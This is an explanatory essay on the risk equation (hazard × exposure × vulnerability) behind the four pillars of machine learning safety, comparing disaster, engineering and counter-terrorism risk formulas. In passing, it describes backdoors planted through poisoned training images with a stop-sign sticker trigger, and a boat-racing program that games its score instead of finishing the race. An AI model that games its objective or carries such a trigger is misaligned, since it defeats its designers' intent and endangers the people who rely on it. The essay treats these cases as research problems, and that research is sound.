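# Hazard, exposure and vulnerability: the risk analysis behind the four pillars of machine learning safety

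## The four pillars and their risk vocabulary

Safety engineering aims to prevent systems from harming people, property or the environment. Safety engineers work on systems such as aircraft, chemical plants, railways and medical devices, and they do much of their work before any accident has happened. They look for what could cause harm, work out how it would happen, and change how the system is designed or run to make the harm less likely or less severe.

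Machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, developed largely outside this tradition. For many years its researchers were busy getting the programs to work at all. In September 2021 Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, asking the field to think about safety as bridge builders do. They pointed out that people who ask for a bridge take its safety for granted and don't specify a "safe bridge".

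The four researchers sorted the work into four pillars and described each by what it does about hazards, meaning sources of potential harm. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, alignment means reducing hazards inherent in the model, and systemic safety means reducing hazards in the system around it. They set out twelve research problems under these pillars.

To be robust, a driving model has to recognise a stop sign even when the sign is tilted, half hidden or displayed on a grid of LEDs. In a short summary of the paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, published under the same title, Hendrycks (2023) gives this as a case where a mistake could be fatal. Researchers can collect unusual examples like these into a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, and look for training methods that raise the score.

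Monitoring includes detecting trojans, or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model, for instance by uploading doctored images to websites from which developers gather training data. In the workshop talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) described a driving model that does well on all its tests but behaves differently when somebody sticks a note on a stop sign in one particular position. Researchers compete, with some planting trojans that are harder to find and others building better detectors.

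The 2021 agenda illustrates alignment with a boat-racing game. A program learned by trial and error to maximise its score without finishing the race, instead going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The designers wanted it to race well and had used the score as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that goal. Alignment researchers look for objectives that are less likely to fail as proxies when a capable program pursues them, and for ways to make programs act cautiously when the objective may be wrong.

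Systemic safety covers what surrounds the model. Even a flawless model runs on ordinary software, and an intruder who breaks into that software can take control of the model. One line of research therefore uses machine learning to find and patch insecure code. Another aims to improve the forecasts that political and military leaders rely on. The argument for it comes from the Cold War, when nuclear weapons were technically reliable but misunderstandings between governments still led to several close calls.

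### The vocabulary

"Hazard" appears in all four definitions, but the 2021 agenda explains the word only briefly, in a footnote to its appendix. A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) provided a fuller vocabulary. Hendrycks and Mazeika complained that writers on AI safety lacked a grounded discussion of risk and relied on half-formed hazard analysis. They were also writing for different readers. In the fifth post of the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the 2021 paper addressed academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. The 2022 paper covers the same four pillars and discusses existential risk openly.

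Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm". By this definition, a tank of toxic liquid is a hazard even when it isn't leaking. An inherent hazard is one that a system poses by its nature, and their example is the hazardous material in a chemical plant. They cite a 1978 article by Trevor Kletz whose title, "What you don't have, can't leak", describes the remedy.

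A systemic hazard comes from the broader social and technical setting, including safety culture and management. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people within five months, are at least partly an example. Hendrycks recalls that Boeing had made unsafe design choices and pressured inspectors so that it could bring the aircraft to market sooner. The design choices were flaws in the aircraft, but the pressure on inspectors was a problem in the organisation that examining the aircraft would not reveal.

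Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to a hazard. Vulnerability is their susceptibility to its damaging effects, or any factor or process that increases that susceptibility. A threat is a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, so a saboteur at the plant is a threat but a corroded pipe is not. A failure mode is a particular way a system might fail, such as a relief valve sticking shut. Failure modes are distinct from hazards, since the toxic liquid is dangerous even if no one has considered that the valve might stick.

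Risk itself gets no definition in words. Hendrycks and Mazeika define some special kinds, such as the tail risk, which has a low probability and can carry large consequences. For risk in general they give an equation from risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The risk equation is "notional", and its multiplication sign means only that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. "Hazard" here stands for how severe and how prevalent the hazard is. The equation describes the risk from one particular hazard. To get the overall risk, an analyst would weight each hazard's risk by that hazard's probability and add up the results. A longer version of the equation divides by the ability to cope, which allows for recovery after an accident.

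The chemical plant shows what the factors mean in practice, and Hendrycks and Mazeika add two further cases, from driving and from computer security.

| Factor to reduce | Leak from a chemical plant | Car crash | Data leak through an outside vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Use less dangerous chemicals | Drive more slowly | Work with more trusted vendors |
| Exposure | Build far from populated areas | Choose less dangerous roads | Limit vendors' access to rooms where sensitive data is stored |
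| Vulnerability | Give workers protective clothing | Wear a seatbelt | Encrypt the data |

Exposure and vulnerability always belong to a particular person or thing, so an analyst has to decide whose risk the equation describes before using it. In the plant example, distance protects the people of the nearest town but not the workers, who are inside the fence, while protective clothing helps only the workers. Only the milder chemical helps both groups.

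### Which pillar lowers which factor

Hendrycks and Mazeika match each pillar to factors in the risk equation. Robustness lowers vulnerability. For example, the stop-sign model that can handle a tilted sign is less vulnerable to an unusual road. Monitoring lowers exposure. Alignment lowers the prevalence and severity of hazards inherent in the model, so a program with a better objective than "maximise the score" is less of a hazard. Systemic safety lowers all three factors for risks that arise in the model's surroundings.

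The link between monitoring and exposure is the least obvious of these, because detecting a hazard does not by itself reduce exposure to it. A detector that flags strange inputs lowers exposure only if its warning leads to a response, such as an operator taking over or the system switching to a cautious fallback.

Alignment has a special place in the scheme because, as Hendrycks said in the 2023 talk, a model that is inherently less bad is still safe after some of the other controls have failed. The milder chemical has the same advantage. Hendrycks complained that "alignment" can mean satisfying users' stated preferences, which may amount to little more than serving a company's business goals, and that some people use it as a new name for AI safety as a whole. The sense that matches the idea of an inherent hazard is narrower, and concerns whether the model is disposed to try to do what people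 want.

The pillars are kinds of remedy rather than categories of hazard, and several of them can apply to a single hazard. The boat race, for example, is a case of proxy gaming, in which a program exploits the gap between a measure and what the measure stands for. The 2021 agenda lists proxy gaming under alignment, but in the talk Hendrycks discussed it under robustness. When a neural network does the scoring, the program being scored behaves like an attacker probing for weak spots, and researchers can respond by making the scorer less vulnerable. Later in the talk he also discussed it under monitoring, since a program that games its score often behaves oddly enough for a detector to notice. Hendrycks and Mazeika allow for this overlap when they describe the pillars as tackling different components of the equation "for a given hazard".

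They present the four pillars as one possible division, noting that a large share of safety research would also fit under three other headings: AI security, which helps models cope with adversaries; transparency, which helps people understand models; and machine ethics, which aims to make models behave ethically. That list has no obvious counterpart to systemic safety, and its headings do not match the factors of the equation.

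### The wet floor

The footnote in the appendix to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* illustrates the same connection with a wet floor, which is a hazard to people. A fan that dries the floor faster lowers the risk, and the footnote classes this as systemic safety. The risk is also lower if people heed a warning sign and keep off the floor, which corresponds to monitoring. Finally, the risk is lower for young adults than for the elderly, who are physically more vulnerable, and this difference corresponds to robustness.

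Alignment has no counterpart in the example because the hazard is a floor, the one at risk is a person, and no model is involved. The footnote's last sentence still lists alignment with the others as making systems "inherently less hazardous". In the *Pragmatic AI Safety* post, Hendrycks and a co-author take alignment to concern hazards that result from models "pursuing the wrong goals", and robustness to concern hazards from sources other than the model. The floor has no goals, but the pedestrian takes the model's place as a system that has to withstand outside hazards, so robustness carries over to the example while alignment does not.

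Adding a machine can repair the example. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward for every square metre it wets, and so floods the corridor. The fan, the sign and the sturdy young adult all still help, but so would alignment, which here means giving the robot a better objective so that it stops flooding the corridor. Without the robot, the nearest equivalent would be a rougher tile that stays safe when wet.

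The footnote differs from the 2022 account in two other ways. First, it describes risk as the hazard's prevalence, times the exposure to it, times its "deleterious effect". That last factor combines severity and vulnerability, since how badly a fall hurts depends partly on the floor and partly on the person who falls. Hendrycks and Mazeika count severity as part of the hazard and treat the person's vulnerability as a separate factor. Second, the footnote mentions only that systemic safety reduces systemic hazards, which fits the fan example because a fan only removes the water. In the 2022 paper, systemic safety also works on exposure and vulnerability.

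### How the wording changed

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* acquired its hazard vocabulary in stages. The paper went through five versions, dated 28 September, 30 October and 25 December 2021, and 29 April and 16 June 2022. When the four researchers announced it, they already described robustness as withstanding hazards and monitoring as identifying them. But they described alignment as "steering ML systems", without mentioning hazards, and called the fourth pillar external safety. The abstract accompanying the June 2022 revision describes alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards" and the fourth pillar, now called systemic safety, as "reducing systemic hazards", so these phrases were added at some point between the announcement and that revision.

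This order of events suggests that the researchers chose the four areas first and fitted the equation to them afterwards, at least for alignment and systemic safety. The paper's section on alignment also suggests this. It is organised around objectives, which can be hard to specify, hard to optimise, brittle, or cause unintended side effects, and a reader could follow all of it without the idea of an inherent hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika claim only that "we can view" the areas as tackling parts of the equation.

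Renaming the fourth pillar from "external" to "systemic" safety also changed its scope. "External" refers only to problems outside the model, while "systemic", as Hendrycks and Mazeika define it, covers management, safety culture and other social factors, including those inside the company that builds the model. The 2021 agenda proposes much narrower research under this heading, on using machine learning to improve cybersecurity and decision-making. The four researchers called the section non-exhaustive and wrote that policy and governance work would be integral to safe deployment, but they kept to technical projects because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

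## Where the risk equation comes from

Hendrycks and Mazeika present the risk equation as part of general risk analysis, whose concepts they say dozens of industries have tested over time. Those industries use more than one formula. The version with hazard, exposure and vulnerability comes from people who study earthquakes, floods and volcanoes. Engineers who design machines usually work with the probability and severity of harm.

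### The Geneva meeting of 1979

In July 1979 the UN's disaster relief office, UNDRO, brought seismologists, engineers, flood specialists and planners to Geneva for four days, partly to agree on what their terms meant. UNDRO's *Report of Expert Group* (1979) describes the conflicting definitions they started with. The office's own handbooks multiplied "natural hazard risk" by "damage probability" and called the result vulnerability. Fournier d'Albe, who spoke for UNESCO's earthquake programme, used "vulnerability" for the proportion of something's value that an earthquake would destroy, and defined risk as the product of seismic hazard, vulnerability and value.

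The definitions that the meeting proposed are close to his. Natural hazard is the probability that a potentially damaging phenomenon occurs in a given area within a given period. Vulnerability is the degree of loss when it does occur, on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). Elements at risk are the people, buildings, services and economic activities in the area. In short form:

Risk = Natural hazard × Vulnerability × Elements at risk

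"Elements at risk" stands where "exposure" stands today. The result is an expected loss, counted in deaths, injuries, damaged property and disrupted business.

An annex to the report gives a more exact version. Floods and earthquakes vary in size, and the damage depends on the size, so a single probability and a single degree of loss will not do. Let x be the magnitude of the event, p(x) the probability density of that magnitude over the period, and α(x) the fraction of value lost at that magnitude. The expected fraction lost, which the meeting called specific risk, is then:

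Specific risk = ∫ α(x) p(x) dx

Planners rarely had enough data to draw a smooth damage curve, so the annex suggests replacing the curve with a few steps and adding up the results. Suppose a riverside district has a 4% chance each year of a shallow flood that destroys a tenth of the value of its houses, and a 1% chance of a deep flood that destroys half. The specific risk is 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.009. If the houses are together worth $60 million, the expected loss is $540,000 a year. The short formula doesn't show that the multiplication is done separately for each size of flood.

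### Why disaster researchers separate the factors

Nobody can make a volcano less violent. The 1979 report points out that where an eruption can destroy everything near it, vulnerability is 100% and almost nothing will lower it. Governments can still reduce the elements at risk by restricting building on the slopes, or by evacuating people when an eruption seems likely. They can also lower vulnerability to falling ash, because sloping roofs are less likely than flat ones to collapse under it and some crops survive it better than others. An official with only a single figure for the risk could not tell which of these measures was worth trying.

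A formula based only on the physical event can also give the same score to events with very different effects, as Montz, Tobin and Hagelman (2017) illustrate with earthquakes in *Risk Assessment*. If risk is probability times magnitude, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake with a 1% chance of occurring in a year scores 0.075, and so does a magnitude 3.75 earthquake with a 2% chance. Neither score depends on how many people live nearby. A rare earthquake caused the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and the losses were so large partly because so many people had settled along the coasts.

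In 1999 David Crichton, who had spent about thirty years in insurance, drew the three factors as a triangle. He explains in *Flood Risk and Insurance in England and Wales* (Crichton, 2005) that the sides are hazard, vulnerability and exposure, and the area is the risk. He compares it to the "fire triangle" of heat, fuel and oxygen, where removing any one side puts the fire out. Crichton's triangle matches the formula only loosely, because a triangle's area is not the product of its sides, but both give zero risk when one factor is missing.

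Floods are a partial exception to the rule that people cannot reduce the hazard. Crichton lists ways to reduce flooding, such as restoring wetlands and paying farmers to let their fields flood, but much of his argument concerns exposure. In 1961 British insurers promised cheap flood cover to every household, wherever it stood, to avert a threat of nationalisation. Crichton blames this promise for much of the later building on floodplains, because it allowed buyers to get mortgages on houses they could not otherwise have afforded to insure. He contrasts this with Scotland, where planners for most of the main population centres had come to oppose new housing where the flood risk was high. To reduce vulnerability, he recommends repairing flooded houses so that the next flood does less damage, and quotes a campaigner's advice to choose tiled floors and put electric sockets at waist height.

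By 2003 the formula was familiar enough to be the title of a paper. *Flood Risk=Hazard×Exposure×Vulnerability* (Kron, 2003) attributes the rise in flood losses to changes in all three factors. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, adopted the same three terms and defined them in the chapter *Determinants of Risk: Exposure and Vulnerability* (2012). As quoted in *The Anatomy of Risk*, an online teaching module, the chapter defines hazard as the possible future occurrence of harmful physical events, exposure as the "inventory of elements" in an area where such events may occur, and vulnerability as the propensity of those elements to suffer harm.

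UNDRR, the UN's current disaster office, adds a fourth term, capacity. Its *Disaster risk* defines the risk as a potential loss over a period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". The function need not be a product, though the office's public website still gives risk as the product of three factors in PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*. Capacity covers people's ability to cope, which Hendrycks and Mazeika put in the denominator of their longer equation.

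The definition of vulnerability has changed the most since 1979, when it meant a measured fraction of value lost. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines it as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or things more susceptible to a hazard. This newer definition includes poverty and bad housing policy, but vulnerability in this sense cannot be read from a damage curve.

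### How engineers and security analysts write risk

The designer of a chainsaw can change the hazard, and product safety standards start from that fact. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write such standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Three things determine that probability: exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

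The guide does not treat vulnerability as a separate factor, but it defines a "vulnerable consumer" as someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information, and it tells designers to consider such people. It also puts remedies in a strict order. Designers should first make the product inherently safe, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions, because guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may not follow the instructions.

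The car industry standard ISO 26262 deals with failures of electrical and electronic systems, such as brakes that do not respond. Engineers rate each dangerous combination of fault and driving situation by severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure here means how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, such as driving fast on a wet road. Controllability is the chance that the driver or someone else can still prevent the harm. The ratings are combined into a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop the part concerned, so the result is a requirement rather than an estimate of expected losses.

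Counter-terrorism analysts often estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the likelihood that somebody attempts an attack, vulnerability is the likelihood that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. A bank with poor locks is vulnerable in this sense even if it could easily afford the loss. A disaster researcher's definition of vulnerability would include how badly the loss would harm the bank.

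| Scheme | What analysts combine | What "exposure" means | What "vulnerability" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDRO, 1979 | Natural hazard, vulnerability, elements at risk | Not a defined term; the elements at risk take its place | Fraction of value lost, from 0 to 1 |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Probability and severity of harm | Contact with a hazardous situation, counted within probability | Not a factor; describes consumers at greater risk |
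| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure, controllability | How often the vehicle is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous | Not a factor |
| Counter-terrorism | Threat, vulnerability, consequence | Not a factor | Likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Hazard, exposure, vulnerability | Extent to which people, property or systems are subject to a hazard | Susceptibility to damage |

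The meaning of "hazard" also varies. The Geneva meeting used it for a probability, while Guide 51 uses it for something that could do harm, whatever the probability. Hendrycks and Mazeika define the word much as Guide 51 does, but in their equation it stands for severity and prevalence. Montz and colleagues cite a 1990 formula by the geographer Mitchell that reverses the usual relationship, making risk one of the factors that produce hazard. In French, "risque" can mean either risk or hazard, according to the entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the standards bodies' online dictionary.

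### A delivery robot on a pavement

Suppose a small delivery robot drives itself along two streets and fails to brake for one in every 100,000 people it meets. It meets 1,000 people a day on a street of offices, where a collision usually leaves a bruise, and 50 people a day on a street with a care home, where many people are frail and a collision may break a hip. Suppose also that the average vulnerability, on the 0-to-1 scale from Geneva, is 0.01 among the office workers and 0.2 among the people near the care home.

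With the disaster formula, the expected harm on the office street is 1,000 × 0.01 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0001 units a day. On the care-home street it is 50 × 0.2 ÷ 100,000, which is also 0.0001. The streets are equally risky because the larger crowd on the office street offsets the greater frailty of people on the care-home street. The operator could slow the robot down to reduce the hazard, or send it out at quiet times to reduce exposure. It has less control over vulnerability, because it can't make pedestrians less easily hurt.

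Under Guide 51, the designer would keep probability and severity apart. A collision is expected about once in 100 days on the office street and once in 2,000 days on the care-home street, where the injury is much worse. The guide defines risk as a "combination" of the two but does not require multiplying them. The designer also judges whether the risk to each affected group is tolerable, and could therefore accept the occasional bruise and reject the rare broken hip, even though the disaster formula gives them equal weight. The guide also ranks remedies, putting a lighter robot with a soft front ahead of a collision sensor, and both ahead of a warning sign.

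ISO 26262 is a standard for road vehicles, so it fits this robot only loosely. An engineer would start with a particular fault, say brakes that fail to engage, and consider it in each situation. The care-home street rates worse on severity, and also on controllability, because a resident with a walking frame may not be able to step aside. It may rate better on exposure, because the robot has someone in front of it less often. If the care-home case still received the stricter grade, that grade would apply to the brakes of every robot of that design, including those that only visit offices.

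The schemes also differ on whether they cover harm that occurs without a malfunction. For example, the robot might stop across a dropped kerb, exactly as programmed, and force a wheelchair user into the road. ISO 26262 leaves this case to other standards because nothing has malfunctioned. It is still a hazard under Guide 51, and an analyst could also apply the disaster formula to it.

### The equation in writing on AI

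Researchers have applied both traditions to AI. Claudio Novelli and colleagues applied the IPCC's scheme to the EU's AI Act, whose risk categories depend largely on the field in which a system is used. They proposed assessing risk in specific scenarios instead, where hazard, exposure and vulnerability can differ between two systems in the same field.

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, gives a short formula and a long one. The short formula, which he calls the classic risk equation, multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity for each hazard and adds up the results. In his example, a volcano in an uninhabited area poses little risk because the severity of an eruption would be low. This treats exposure as part of severity, whereas Guide 51 treats it as part of probability. Two analysts using two-factor formulas could therefore disagree about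 which factor goes down when people move away.

The long formula removes this ambiguity by listing exposure separately:

Risk = Probability × Severity × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks groups probability and severity as the "intrinsic hazard level", which reduces the four factors to the familiar three. In his wet floor example, probability is the chance that someone walking on the floor slips. Probability and exposure together determine how likely an accident is, while severity and vulnerability determine how bad it will be. The four-factor formula therefore splits each half of the engineers' formula in two, and the two traditions are compatible as long as the analyst says where exposure belongs.

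The textbook changes some details of the 2022 paper's analysis. Probability is now one of the factors, whereas the analyst previously applied it afterwards as a weight. The time a floor stays slippery now counts towards exposure, so a fan that dries it faster would reduce exposure as well as remove the hazard. The textbook also matches the hazard factor to research on "control" rather than alignment, and treats systemic safety as a separate approach to a system's surroundings.

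Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for estimating the risk of an AI system while it runs, take a different route. They define risk as expected harm. For each possible outcome ω, they multiply the size of the harm, L(ω), by its probability, p(ω), and then add up all the outcomes. The number of people affected is part of L, so exposure has no term of its own. They then divide the total by source:

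R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

Each source receives a risk budget, and the system is acceptable if the total risk stays within the total budget, so a bad dataset can use budget that the hardware does not need. Because the risks are added, a perfect dataset leaves the risks from hardware and model unchanged, whereas zero exposure in the disaster formula makes the whole risk zero. Banerjee and Raju call the division a first approximation and do not claim that the three parts are causally independent. The division helps an operator decide which component to repair, while the disaster formula helps in deciding whether to change the system, keep people away from it or protect them.

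The equation behind the pillars belongs to the disaster tradition. In the textbook, Hendrycks calls the longer version the "Disaster Risk Equation". The 2022 definition of vulnerability, as factors and processes that increase susceptibility, is also very close to the UN's wording. Guide 51, by contrast, has no vulnerability factor for robustness to reduce. Some AI risk researchers still prefer the engineers' approach. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to Guide 51 because it focuses on protecting people from harm.

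Of the four pillars, alignment has the strongest claim to engineering origins. Hendrycks's case for it and the order of remedies in Guide 51 both rest on the point that other safeguards can fail. Disaster researchers had less need for such a principle because they could seldom redesign the hazard, whereas developers of a machine learning model can at least partly redesign it because they make it.

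## What multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability assumes

Hendrycks and Mazeika call their equation "notional" and say that its multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Read that way, the equation can't be used to calculate a risk, but it is still useful. If the factors interact, the effect of changing one depends on the others, so a seatbelt matters more on a motorway than in a car park. An engineer can also take each factor in turn and look for a way to lower it. Matching the pillars to the factors requires only this limited use of the equation.

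Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability lets an analyst rank hazards, put a value on each safety measure, and calculate how much a cut in one factor offsets a rise in another. Those results depend on several assumptions. The US Department of Homeland Security tested them in practice when it used the counter-terrorism formula, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, to help decide what to protect. Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Research Council published as *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010).

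### Zeros, percentages and scores

If any factor in a product is zero, the risk is zero. That is correct if the factor really is zero, since an avalanche harms nobody on a mountain with no people, roads or buildings. But analysts work with estimates, and an estimate of zero can be wrong. Suppose an engineer believes that a computer running a dangerous program has no network connection, and enters zero for exposure. If there is a 1% chance that somebody left a cable plugged in, and the cable would put 10,000 other machines within reach, the expected exposure is 100 machines. Entering zero is then a serious mistake if the hazard is severe.

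Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, write risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards can make it as small as anyone likes but never zero. Their example is the ocean, which is a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth*. Hendrycks and Mazeika also think zero risk is impossible in real systems, partly because of adversaries and unknown unknowns. A defender of the product can accept this, because the analyst should enter for each factor an average over everything that might be true, and that average will rarely be exactly zero.

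Multiplying the factors also means that cutting any one of them by a given percentage, such as 20%, cuts the risk by the same percentage. AI Safety Book's *Risk Decomposition*, a page on the website of Hendrycks's textbook, uses the example of an icy road, where grit lowers the hazard and driving only when essential lowers exposure. Driving 20% less cuts the risk by about 20%, as long as the journeys the driver gives up were as dangerous as the rest. A 20% cut in the hazard is harder to define, because a little grit could save a car that would have stopped a metre too late but makes no difference to one that would have stopped in time anyway.

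The best reply is to choose scales that suit the formula. If analysts double a hazard's score only when the expected harm doubles, equal cuts are worth the same by definition. Exposure often has such a scale already, because analysts can count journeys or people. For hazard and vulnerability, somebody has to measure how harm changes as each one changes.

Even when the factors are measured on suitable scales, the amount of risk a safety measure removes depends on the other factors. If the risk is 100 units, halving exposure removes 50, but only 25 if other work has already halved vulnerability. Researchers working on monitoring therefore cannot say how much risk their work removes without knowing how robust the model is.

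The Department of Homeland Security did not treat its factors equally. In some grant programmes it gave threat a weight of 0.20, later cut to 0.10, so that the rankings would depend less on guesses about terrorists. In a plain product such a weight changes nothing, because multiplying every threat by 0.20 shrinks every risk in the same proportion. The National Research Council committee suspected that the department was weighting logarithms instead, which amounts to this formula:

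Risk = Threat^0.2 × (Vulnerability × Consequence)^0.8

Halving the threat now lowers the risk by only 13%, while halving vulnerability lowers it by 43%. The committee objected that a low weight was the wrong way to deal with uncertainty about threats, and wanted the department to state the uncertainty openly.

Multiplying scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose each extra point on both scales stands for ten times as much of the real quantity. A hazard rated 1 with an exposure of 5 scores 5, and a hazard rated 2 with an exposure of 3 scores 6. In real quantities, the first pair is 10 × 100,000, or a million, and the second is 100 × 1,000, or a hundred thousand, so the smaller risk gets the higher score. Scores on scales like these are logarithms, so an analyst should add them, which is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The National Research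 Council committee found that the department sometimes added its terms and sometimes multiplied them, which made the results impossible to compare.

Risk matrices, the grids on which managers rate probability and impact in broad bands, have the same weakness. Eight to Late (2009), a blog, explains a proof by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. When more likely events tend to be less severe, a matrix can do worse than a random ranking. Scores are still useful for sorting a long list or starting a discussion. If the quantities behind the bands are known, an analyst can avoid the problem by multiplying them instead of the scores.

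### When the factors move together

Suppose a hazard has a level of 1 on half the days and 9 on the other half, and so does exposure to it. Each averages 5, and the product of the averages is 25. This is the true average risk if the two are independent, because all four combinations are then equally common. If they rise and fall together, the risk is 1 × 1 on half the days and 9 × 9 on the other half, so it averages 41. If exposure is high whenever the hazard is low, the risk is 9 every day.

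The general rule is:

Average of (Hazard × Exposure) = Average hazard × Average exposure + Covariance

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. If hazard and exposure each alternate between 1 and 9, their covariance is 16 when they rise together and −16 when they move in opposite directions. The error from multiplying averages can grow with the number of factors. If vulnerability also alternates between 1 and 9, and all three rise together, the true average of their product is 365, while the product of their averages is 125.

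Many people stay at home when the roads are icy, so exposure falls as the hazard rises. Hazard and exposure can also rise together, as when fresh snow makes avalanches more likely and brings out skiers. A machine learning model can change several factors at once, for instance when it both takes an action and checks that action.

An analyst can deal with this by multiplying the factors to get each day's risk and then averaging over the days, which gives the correct 41 or 9. The annex to UNDRO's 1979 report did something similar when it combined probability and damage separately for each size of flood. But this method needs records of the factors together, so separate averages for hazard and exposure are not enough.

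Even in flood analysis, one factor can respond to another over time. The National Research Council committee treated natural hazards as the case where multiplication makes sense, because a storm strikes whether or not a building is weak. But one of the deeper uncertainties it listed for flood analysis is that better flood protection tends to attract development to the floodplain, which increases the damage when a flood gets through. A stronger levee lowers vulnerability at first, but exposure then rises as people build behind it.

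### Attackers who look for weakness

Unlike a storm, a terrorist or a thief can look for a weak target. The threat to a building therefore depends on how vulnerable it is, and using a formula that treats the two as independent can lead to the wrong choice of defence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the security formula for leaving out such correlations.

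A company owns two warehouses, and losing either would cost it $100 million. An attack on either would succeed 80% of the time, and an analyst expects one attack this year, equally likely to be on either. The company can afford to harden one warehouse thoroughly, cutting an attack's chance of success there to 20%, or to harden both partly, cutting it to 60% at each. By the formula, the thorough option leaves an expected loss of $50 million and the partial option leaves $60 million. But an attacker who notices the new defences will go to the other warehouse, where an attack still succeeds 80% of the time. The thorough option therefore leaves an expected loss of $80 million, so the company should harden both warehouses partly.

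Cox recommends modelling the attacker's choice directly. The analyst works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, and the defender then picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss. In the warehouse example, the defender would choose partial hardening.

The National Research Council committee similarly thought that threat, vulnerability and consequence were a sound way to organise information about risk, but that their product was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It advised the department to write Risk = f(T,V,C) instead, where f is whatever function fits the case. The committee judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes much more favourably, because they use extensive data and analysts have checked them against real events.

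If Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation is read as notional, it is already close to f(T,V,C). Their definition of a threat includes the intent to exploit a vulnerability, which implies that threat and vulnerability are connected. People who try to get around a model's safety training look for the requests on which that training is weakest. Fixing one weakness may send them to another, so the fix reduces risk by less than the product would suggest.

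Probability theory offers a good defence of multiplication. The chance of a successful attack always equals the chance of an attack times the chance that it succeeds if it happens, however closely the two are connected. The National Research Council committee accepted that analysts could in principle estimate such conditional probabilities and multiply them. It objected that every new defence changes the attacker's choice, and therefore the probabilities, and that a simple product cannot represent this feedback.

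Another difficulty is that the attacker may know more than the analyst. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two possible attacks. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so the best defense is to prepare heavily for B, which saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for preparing lightly for both.

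Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker tries A. Preparing only for B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but preparing lightly for both now saves 576,000. The best defence changed because of what the attacker could learn, even though the defender's estimates of each plan's chance of success were correct throughout.

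An attacker can even use the risk analysis itself. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the attacker reads the defender's ranking of five attacks and chooses the middle one, because the defender is probably ready for the top two and the bottom two will probably fail.

Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. He also quoted the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack, and that nobody had shown that the formula works better than chance. Their argument is strongest against ranking targets by score, and much weaker against using the three terms as headings, which the 2010 committee endorsed.

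### Adding up hazards and averaging the harm

The total risk is the sum of the risks from single hazards if each hazard does its harm separately. Suppose a town has a 1% chance each year of a fire that burns two houses before the fire brigade puts it out, and a 1% chance of a broken water main, which burns none. The expected losses add up to 0.02 houses a year. But if an earthquake causes both, the brigade has no water and the fire burns 200 houses. The expected loss is then 2 houses a year, a hundred times as much.

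Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that hazards are "neither isolated nor independent", and discuss feedback loops and other nonlinear causes. One way to account for interactions between hazards is to list each combination separately. Kaplan and Garrick require the entries on such a list to be mutually exclusive, so "fire alone" and "fire with a broken main" would be separate entries, and their risks could be added without double counting. But the list soon gets long, because ten hazards can occur, alone or together, in 1,023 ways.

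Adding risks also requires a common unit. The National Research Council committee advised against combining the risks of terrorism and natural disasters into one figure and preferred to set them side by side, partly because people disagree about how much weight to give deaths, economic losses and fear. It regarded the choice of weights as a political question rather than a scientific one.

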